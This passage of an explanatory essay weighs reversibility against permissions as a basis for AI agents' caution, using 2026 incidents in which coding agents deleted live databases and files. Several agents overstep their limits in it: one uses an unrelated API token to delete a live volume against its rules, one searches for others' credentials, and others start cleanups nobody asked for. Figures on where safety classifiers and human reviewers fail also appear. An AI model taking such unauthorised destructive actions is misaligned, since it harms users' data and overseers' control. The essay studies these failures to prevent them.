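If reviewers catch only a share q of mistakes, asking prevents only that share of the expected loss. The agent should then ask when q · p[rc + (1 − r)L] exceeds k. With the same numbers as before, the thresholds are:

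| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Ask when r is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.976 |
| 50% | 0.951 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers early in a session) | 0.85 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | 0.82 |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after fifty or more prompts) | 0.50 |
| 2.5% or less | Never |

An agent should ask fewer questions when its reviewers are worse at catching mistakes, because a question that rarely stops a mistake isn't worth the interruption. The testers' record also shows a drawback of asking that the rule leaves out. If reviewers grow less alert with every prompt, an unnecessary question now makes a necessary one later less useful.

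The lower threshold doesn't make any action safer. Suppose somebody could undo an action 96% of the time (r = 0.96), and acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.82. Asking a reviewer who catches half the mistakes brings the total to 0.91, because asking adds 0.5 and half of the 0.82 remains. Asking is therefore not worthwhile, but the agent still shouldn't act immediately if it can first make a backup that adds 0.1 and raises r to 0.999. The total expected loss then falls to about 0.14. A backup works equally well whether or not anyone is paying attention, so it becomes more attractive as review gets weaker.

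A backup can't undo a message to a customer or a payment that nobody will refund. When nobody can undo the action, acting without asking has an expected loss of 20. A perfect reviewer reduces this to 0.5, but one who catches half the mistakes reduces it only to 10.5. If the action is worth 5 to the user, the agent should go ahead if it has the perfect reviewer but not if it has the weaker one. With the weaker reviewer, it may still be able to do useful work short of the irreversible step, such as drafting the message without sending it.

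Operators can also improve the review itself, which may be well worth doing for the least reversible actions. IMDA suggests keeping approval requests short, making the risk clear, and asking reviewers to justify high-risk decisions in writing. Suppose a careful review of this kind costs 2 instead of 0.5 but catches 90% of mistakes. For an action that somebody could undo half the time, the total expected cost is about 3 with the careful review and about 9 with a hasty one that catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did.

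Automated checks, by contrast, cost very little. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the commands that the testers saw. If such a check costs 0.01, it is worth running before every action in this example, even one that somebody could certainly undo. Reversibility then determines when an agent should also involve a person or make a backup. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

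### The value of keeping an option open

The rule treats caution as a way to prevent losses, but caution can also let an agent choose later, when it knows more. Economists worked this out for land development in the 1970s. The central papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's paper on the same effect, published that year.

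Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A decision-maker can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Nobody can reverse development, and the benefits in the second period are uncertain until that period begins. Developing now fixes both periods, while preserving now leaves the second choice open. Let B₀ be the second-period benefit if the land stays undeveloped and B₁ the benefit if it is developed. The *option value* of waiting is

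E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the decision-maker can expect by learning the benefits and then choosing. The second is what they can expect by choosing now on the averages. The difference can't be negative, because somebody who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which leaves this value out.

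An agent faces the same problem in miniature. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being right, in which case it gains 10, and a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case it loses 10. The agent has three ways to proceed:

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Waiting, at a cost of 1, to find out whether the action is right is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, because the agent then acts only if it is right.
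- Acting at once with an undo that costs 1 is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7.

In Fisher's formula, the option value is 7 − 4 = 3, which falls to 2 after subtracting the 1 lost by waiting. The undo does better because the agent needs it only when the action turns out to be wrong, whereas it would have to wait every time. The positive case for reversibility is that a dependable undo lets an agent work quickly without taking on the usual risk.

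Acting at once loses its advantage if the undo fails too often. If the undo works with probability r, and a failed undo leaves the full loss of 10, acting at once is worth 4 + 2.7r. This is less than the 6 from waiting when r is below about 0.74. Waiting is also better if an undo that always works still leaves a loss of more than about 3.3.

Delay has value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, makes this a condition of the whole theory. An agent gains nothing by pausing for a minute and then running the same command. But agents can often learn a lot with little effort by listing the files a command would delete or checking who else uses a database. Option value is therefore a better argument for checking first than for holding back in general.

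The value of the option varies. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. By analogy, an agent's operator might gain more from estimating the permanent loss realistically than from refining a theory of the value of waiting.

### Objections

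Some reversible actions do harm at once, as when an agent switches off a hospital's records system for an hour. A check based only on reversibility would allow this. In the rule, such harm belongs in the undo cost c, and if c is large the agent should ask first, even if somebody can certainly undo the action. This answers the objection, but it requires the agent to estimate how harmful an action is as well as how reversible.

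Conversely, many trivial actions, such as sending a thank-you note, are irreversible. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which an organisation can require approval, alongside making payments and permanently deleting data. If an organisation required approval for every message, its staff would soon approve them all without reading them, and IMDA warns about alert fatigue. Trivial messages call for little caution because their permanent loss L is small, provided the agent can tell a harmless acknowledgement from one that accepts a contract.

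Private data is harder to account for, because a gate that checks only for changed data would class reading it as safe. One can count what the agent has learned as part of the state, which accurately makes reading irreversible. But then every read would count as irreversible, and the agent would still need to know which information is private and from whom. Those are questions about access, which reversibility answers only indirectly.

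Dayos's scheme may show how easily people overlook this. It counts access requests among the fully reversible tickets that its agent can handle without an engineer. An administrator can withdraw access quickly, but a person who should never have had it may already have read the files.

Inaction can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending money that nobody can recover but allows warming that may also be permanent. An agent that waits overnight for permission to install a security update leaves the flaw open all night. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when nobody is available to approve them, which is sensible for most office work but could be the wrong choice here. In the rule, k includes the harm from delay. If a night's delay causes a loss of 30, asking is worse than taking an action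 with an expected loss of 20. The practical answer is for the principal to authorise urgent updates beforehand, because the agent's own calculation doesn't give it permission to install them.

Reversibility offers no good reply to the objection that being able to undo something doesn't give anyone the right to do it. Returning a neighbour's car undamaged doesn't mean the driver had permission to take it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The search altered nothing, but Anthropic designed its classifier to block it because the credentials might belong to a different task. The classifier's instructions distinguish actions the user has authorised from those that merely relate to the user's goal.

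Anthropic's test results suggest that authority is also harder to judge than reversibility. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action, such as a force push, was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning a force push. The sample is small, but a better estimate of reversibility would not have prevented these errors.

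### What permissions still have to do

These objections show that an estimate of reversibility cannot replace permissions. Permissions still have to record what the principal has authorised, control access to private information, leave a trail for audits and limit the damage when the estimate is wrong.

IMDA describes a payroll system from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, that relies mostly on permissions. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. It also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never receives them. These controls work the same way whether or not the bank could recall a mistaken payment.

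Reversibility can help determine how an agent should handle actions it is already allowed to take, a narrower task for which permission categories work badly. Claude Code's classifier does something similar when it allows an ordinary push but blocks a forced one. A low estimate of reversibility can be a reason to ask a question or make a backup first, but a high estimate should never be a reason to allow an action that the permissions forbid.

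### Reversibility in law and official guidance

Lawmakers and regulators already use reversibility as one consideration among several. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must weigh eleven criteria when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Others include the severity of possible harm, how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it.

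Under the same criterion, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, whatever technical remedies exist. If a system wrongly cuts off a disabled person's support and this harms their health, restoring the payments a month later would not make the outcome easily reversible. In the terms of the asking rule, c does not count as small under the Act in such cases. Article 7 applies to decisions about whole categories of AI use, so it doesn't require an agent to estimate the reversibility of a particular tool call.

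Singapore's framework comes closer to that. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA published an expanded version in May. It lists five factors that affect how severe an agent's failure would be:

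- the field in which the agent works and how much error it tolerates
- the agent's access to sensitive data
- its access to external systems
- the scope of its actions, such as whether it can write as well as read
- how easily someone can reverse its changes

IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a sale or a contract does. It lists access to sensitive data separately, so that a harmful read isn't treated as safe just because it changed nothing. Another list covers factors that affect the likelihood of failure, including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

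Dayos applied this approach to IT tickets, scoring each type on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles low-severity, reversible tickets such as password resets by itself. For about 30% of tickets, including corrections to links between business systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software, though Dayos says it will reconsider this as safeguards improve.

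The framework's example from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, is less convincing. IMDA presents the default approvals in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, as a way to handle higher-stakes or irreversible actions, but they are mostly ordinary permission categories. CodeBuddy can read without approval but needs it to edit files or run shell commands. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project, even though shell commands can do far more lasting damage. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands, which need fresh approval even if the user has allowed similar ones before.

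## When deployed agents destroyed data

In 2026, users of several coding agents reported losing live databases, project folders and, in one case, nearly every file on a computer. Their accounts show how destructive tool calls happen in ordinary work and which safeguards would have prevented the losses.

There are three kinds of failure. An agent may destroy something other than what it meant to. It may have the right target but misjudge how much the action will affect or which backups will survive. Or it may disregard a risk stated in its instructions. A single incident can involve more than one of these.

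### A cleanup that reached the live system

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. He also runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site into the same setup as the platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he writes that Claude had advised him to keep the two separate and that he overruled it.

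The setup depended on Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything listed there. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent. He wanted to delete only the duplicates, so he had the agent identify them.

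While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched an archive containing the old state file for the agent to use for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then wrote that it couldn't complete the deletion with its current approach and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". The command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers, along with the automatic snapshots that should have served as backups.

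The agent misjudged what its command would destroy. `terraform destroy` would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates if the state file had listed only those, but the agent had just replaced that file with another. The agent announced the command, and Grigorev could have stopped it, but he let it run because the reasoning sounded right to him. He would probably have approved it at a prompt too.

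Neither Grigorev nor the agent could undo the deletion. He paid for a higher level of AWS support to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. During the night, he had to consider that the older courses' data might be gone for good. AWS support found a snapshot that didn't appear in his console and restored the data, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the loss.

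Grigorev blames himself, which makes his account easier to trust. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Before the incident, he had assumed that his backups would work. An automated job now tests whether they do by building a new database from the latest backup every night and running a query on it. An estimate of reversibility should depend on this kind of evidence.

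### PocketOS and the token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system. Crane gives the customer's side of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

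The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, without a confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane.

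When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation. A model's after-the-fact explanation may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of what led to the action, but Railway also concluded that the agent had treated deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

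PocketOS is also the clearest case of an agent disregarding a known risk. The agent's instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. The purpose of that rule plainly extended to deleting a volume, although the rule didn't literally apply because the deletion wasn't a git command. The agent itself later described the deletion as far worse than a forced push.

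#### The conflict over the token

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names, and he writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest level available, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single project, which a customer could narrow to one environment. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

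In both accounts, a token meant for managing domain names could delete the live database. A narrower token might not have helped much. The levels Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works rather than what it can do, and a token for managing live domain names probably needs access to the live environment. A later retelling, Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), contradicts both parties by naming an AWS key instead.

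#### The conflict over recovery

Crane published his account a little over 30 hours after the deletion. Railway kept its ordinary volume backups in the volume itself, and Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

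Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the incident, while PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". The accounts are consistent if Crane was describing the situation before Railway recovered the data. There is only Railway's word that every booking was recovered.

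As at DataTalks.Club, only the provider could fully undo the deletion. Reversibility also depended on how the agent made the request. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request through the API, like the agent's, took effect immediately. A check based on how the dashboard handled deletion would therefore have wrongly rated the agent's request as restorable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so the same request would now be much easier to undo.

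### Links that led out of the test copy

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported the claim in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has since disappeared, and the developer's account is the only source for the incident.

The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the developer had told it to change only a test copy. The test copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. Removing a junction leaves those files intact, but deleting its contents destroys them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains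 that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

The agent started in the right folder but misjudged how far the deletion would reach, another error of scope. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository beyond recovery, and the developer apparently had no copy on another machine. A version history is normally a good reason to treat deleted files as restorable, but this one was stored where the same deletion could reach it.

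### The home-directory deletions

In July 2026, developers began reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted their files. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, lost nearly everything on his Mac. The model told him it had noticed the problem and stopped the process, but only after many files were gone. According to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), a Chinese technology report, he could not recover them.

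By Joey Kudish's account in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the model completed his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had never requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent handling part of the work), which started deleting files from his home directory, the folder for a user's own files. Kudish had backups and recovered.

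OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports of deletions by Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained on X (reproduced in Willison, 2026) that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to change `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted `$HOME` itself.

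`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs look up, and it normally contains the path to the user's home directory. A common way to test software without touching the user's real settings is to point `$HOME` at an empty folder. This can go wrong if the agent changes the variable in one tool call and deletes `$HOME` in the next, intending to remove the temporary folder. If the harness starts a new shell for each call, the change is lost before the deletion runs, and `$HOME` again refers to the user's own files.

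According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI considers such deletions extremely rare but accepts that they shouldn't happen even without protections. It had warned before the release that the model could be careless with destructive actions. After the reports, it promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission settings (Techzine, *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*).

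### Live databases in place of test ones

Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover the database that Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, lost to the same model. 鹭羽 reports that Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data to try out an app on his own machine. The model produced it, ran some tests and then began clearing data. In a screenshot that eWeek describes, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied the tables of the live database.

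Tests of this kind often empty a database so that every run starts from the same point, which is harmless in a test database. It isn't clear whether the model mistook the live database for a test one or never checked which one it was using. The model couldn't restore the data automatically, but Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

Later that month, a developer on Reddit described a similar mistake by Claude Opus 5. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, relays the account, but nothing else supports it. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. The agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and fix problems with its structure and content.

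The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command may need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including the users and reviews. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from out-of-date instructions, so two tables disappeared. The agent stopped to check for damage only after the loss. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

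The "diff" command was dangerous only because of the address it was given for its shadow database. Its name suggests that it only reads, and it does no lasting harm when the shadow database is disposable, so a permission rule or reversibility estimate based on the name would probably let it through.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a smaller mistake with a similar effect, reported by another Reddit user. The user wanted to delete temporary Python folders, but a misplaced backslash made the agent's script wipe the drive instead.

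### Why a correct estimate would not have caught the wrong target

Suppose GPT-5.6 had estimated the reversibility of its action before deleting the home directory. It meant to delete a temporary directory that it had just set up. Nobody could restore that directory, but nobody would want to, so suppose its loss counts as 1. In the earlier example, an agent made mistakes 2% of the time and asking a person counted as a loss of 0.5. With those numbers, the expected loss is 0.02, so the agent would be right to delete a temporary directory without asking. But the command deleted a home directory, for which the permanent loss might be 1,000.

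Better general knowledge of reversibility would not have changed the result. The model could have known that deleting someone's home directory is disastrous and still done it, because it didn't think that was what it was doing. The same is true of an agent that mistakenly thinks it is emptying a test database.

An estimate can allow for this by including the chance that the target is wrong. If there is a chance e that the path leads to something worth 1,000, the expected loss rises by 1,000e, and asking is worthwhile when e is above roughly 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An agent is unlikely to know its error rate that precisely, but it can look up where `$HOME` points and count the files there with almost no effort. Something is wrong if the count is 300,000 for a directory the agent made a minute ago.

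A useful check therefore has to examine the particular call, with its variables, links and addresses resolved to what they refer to at that moment. Human reviewers need to see the resolved values too. They will approve a request to delete a temporary directory, but would probably refuse if the request showed the full path of their own home directory.

Errors of scope are sometimes easier to catch. At PocketOS, deleting a volume through the API was permanent in every environment, so a check that accounted for this would have given a low reversibility estimate even for the staging volume the agent had in mind. The check could have stopped the agent without correcting its false belief. But a rule that also weighs severity might still have allowed the deletion, because it would treat losing a staging volume as minor.

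### What would have prevented each loss

A backup doesn't stop a deletion, but it can stop the deletion from becoming a permanent loss.

| Case | Permission rule | Reversibility check | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, if it barred the agent from running `terraform destroy` | Only if it listed what the swapped state file contained | Yes, if Terraform couldn't delete it; AWS had a copy |
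| PocketOS | Yes, with a token that couldn't delete volumes | Probably, if it knew the API had no undo | Yes; Railway had off-site copies |
| 48,218 project files | Only if it applied to the files' real location | Only if it followed the junctions | Yes, but apparently none existed elsewhere |
| Home directories | Yes, for files outside the project folder | Only if it looked up `$HOME` | Yes; Kudish had one |
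| Lemos's database | Yes, if the agent had no access to live data | Only if it identified the database as live | Yes, except for the last hour's changes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, with read-only access to the live database | Only if it recognised the address and knew what Prisma would do | Mostly |

Permission rules work well in these cases, even when an agent targets the wrong files. Codex's sandbox would have blocked the deletion of files outside the project folder however the model interpreted `$HOME`. This is an argument for permission categories and against relaxing them for agents that have become good at judging reversibility.

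An agent with read-only access can't repair a live database, and a sandbox doesn't protect the project folder in which the agent has to work. The developer with the junctions had told the agent to work only on a test copy, but had not enforced this technically. A technical restriction would have had to follow the junctions to the files' actual locations.

Backups worked in the widest range of circumstances, because they don't depend on anyone understanding the command. On 4 November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross points out that Dropbox kept the version history where Claude couldn't reach it. The deletions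 in the other cases could reach the snapshots at DataTalks.Club, the volume backups at PocketOS and the Git history in the junction case.

An agent's estimate of reversibility should therefore count a backup only if the action cannot also delete it. Railway documents that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so PocketOS's agent could have found this out beforehand. Grigorev recovered his data from a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console, so an agent that checked the console after the deletion would have wrongly rated the loss as permanent. But assuming that a provider holds a hidden copy would be a far more dangerous error.

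### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

One widely reported case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality television series. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relates that the newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim the next day and quoted TV4's reply that the cause was "the human factor".

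Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors are putting the season together again for 2027. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but it gave its explanation on the record, while the original claim is anonymous. The case doesn't belong in a count of agents' mistakes unless better evidence appears.

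Collections of incidents also describe real cases inaccurately. The OECD runs a monitor that summarises news reports with AI. Its entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev lost the data, though AWS had restored it a week earlier. Similarly, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". That was true when Crane wrote, but by Railway's account it was no longer true a few days later. Using these entries to estimate how often deletions are permanent would give too high a figure.

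Even if every reported case is accurate, the reports don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions or users they came from. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Those cases could have come from a million sessions or from billions. Three named users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their data, which would be one in 1,000 users if 3,000 people had used the model with full access, or one in a million if three million had.

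The reports are also a skewed sample of the failures. Someone who restores a deleted folder in two minutes rarely writes about it, and a company that loses customer data has good reasons to keep quiet. Founders with large followings attract reporters when they post, and one event can produce dozens of articles. The share of these cases that involved a wrong target is therefore weak evidence of how common wrong targets are among all agents' mistakes.

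A provider could better estimate how often agents destroy data by sampling destructive calls from its own logs and asking the affected users what they lost and what they recovered. It would have to choose whether to count by call, session or user, and it would have to separate full-access sessions from sandboxed ones. To judge whether agents are worse than the people they replace, it would also need to know how often people with the same access delete the wrong thing.

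## Penalising actions that close off future options

Reinforcement learning researchers were studying accidental damage well before language models could run shell commands. In their standard example, a robot carrying a box across a room breaks a vase on the way because the designer rewarded the delivery and never mentioned the vase. No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone, so an impact penalty is meant to work without such a list. It reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own future options, so breaking the vase lowers the reward even if the designer never thought of vases.

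Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021, and its experiments used small simulated worlds. Several obvious measures of irreversibility gave agents a reason to behave badly, and some of the same faults could affect a check on tool calls.

### Baselines and deviation measures

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two choices. The baseline is the state with which the designer compares the agent's state. The deviation measure, d, is a number for how far apart the two are. At each step the agent then receives

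r − λ · d(s, b)

where r is the ordinary reward, s the state the agent has reached, b the baseline state and λ the weight of the penalty.

Penalising irreversible actions is more flexible than banning them. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't cook an omelette, because it can't put the eggs back together. Under a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

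The most direct deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ under any policy

where γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is exactly 1, reachability is simply the probability that the agent can get there at all, which is close to the planning definition of reversibility. The measure called *unreachability* is then 1 − R(s, b).

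Unreachability ignores magnitude, which is a serious fault. Once the agent has done one thing it can't undo, the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to break an egg, after which the penalty gives it no reason not to set the kitchen on fire.

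The same problem appears in a small test world called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because even after pushing the box back from the right, the agent is on the other side of it. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the full penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

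### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy was to look at every state the agent might want to reach later, and not only at the way back. *Relative reachability* is defined as

d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ max( R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

where the sum runs over all n states x. For each state, the formula takes the reachability lost by being in s instead of b. It counts a state that has become easier to reach as zero, and then averages.

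Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent incurs the penalty once. A shortcut gives a reward of 10 but makes four of the ten states unreachable, so its deviation is 0.4. A detour gives a reward of 8 and leaves every state reachable. After the penalty, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.4λ and the detour is still worth 8, so the detour is worth more when λ exceeds 5.

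Now suppose the detour also makes one state unreachable. It is then worth 8 − 0.1λ and beats the shortcut once λ exceeds about 6.7. If that state is the baseline, and the shortcut also makes the baseline unreachable, the unreachability measure gives both routes a penalty of 1, so the shortcut stays ahead by 2 whatever the weight.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the measure also penalises changes that the agent can undo only slowly. If γ is 0.99 and a state that was one step away is now eleven steps away, its reachability falls by about 0.095.

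### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well when nobody else changes anything. When other people do, the agent has a reason to prevent their irreversible actions, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. They tested for it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Relative to the starting state, eaten sushi is a permanent loss, so an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the dish away.

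The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the result of its own task. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation and the agent kept incurring a penalty. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

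*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to reverse it later.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the combinations in their three worlds. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 0 means the unwanted behaviour and 1 means the best possible.

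- In the Box world, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline and relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline.
- In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the other two.
- In the vase world, most versions of the penalty scored 0 with the inaction baseline, and all of them did well with the stepwise one. The exceptions counted only permanent losses. Taking a vase off a belt isn't permanent, so the agent had nothing to offset.

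Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. However, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. Two of the three worlds therefore mainly test for damage that the penalty can cause, and only the Box world shows a penalty preventing damage. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a measure the agent never saw. A designer who had that measure could use it as the reward and would not need a penalty.

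Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some jobs. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver stops acting at any point. An agent driving the car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

### Delayed effects

Comparing states immediately after each action misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the agent is comparing its state with one in which the vase was already falling, so the vase breaks in the baseline too.

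The usual way to penalise delayed effects is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates the future twice, once from the state after its action and once from the state in which it did nothing. In both simulations, it takes no further action. If the agent lets go of a vase, the vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

Even with the rollout, an agent may have no reason to prevent harm that its earlier action set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the door of the house to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to do so. The same fault would matter for an agent that opens a port in a firewall to finish a job,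 since the penalty gives it no reason to close the port afterwards.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never left the house gives it a reason to close the door, but this is the inaction baseline again, which brings back the problem of offsetting. Krakovna, posting as Vika, described this dilemma in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. One way to resolve it is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every moment the task remains done. The agent would then lose its reward if it put the vase back on the belt.
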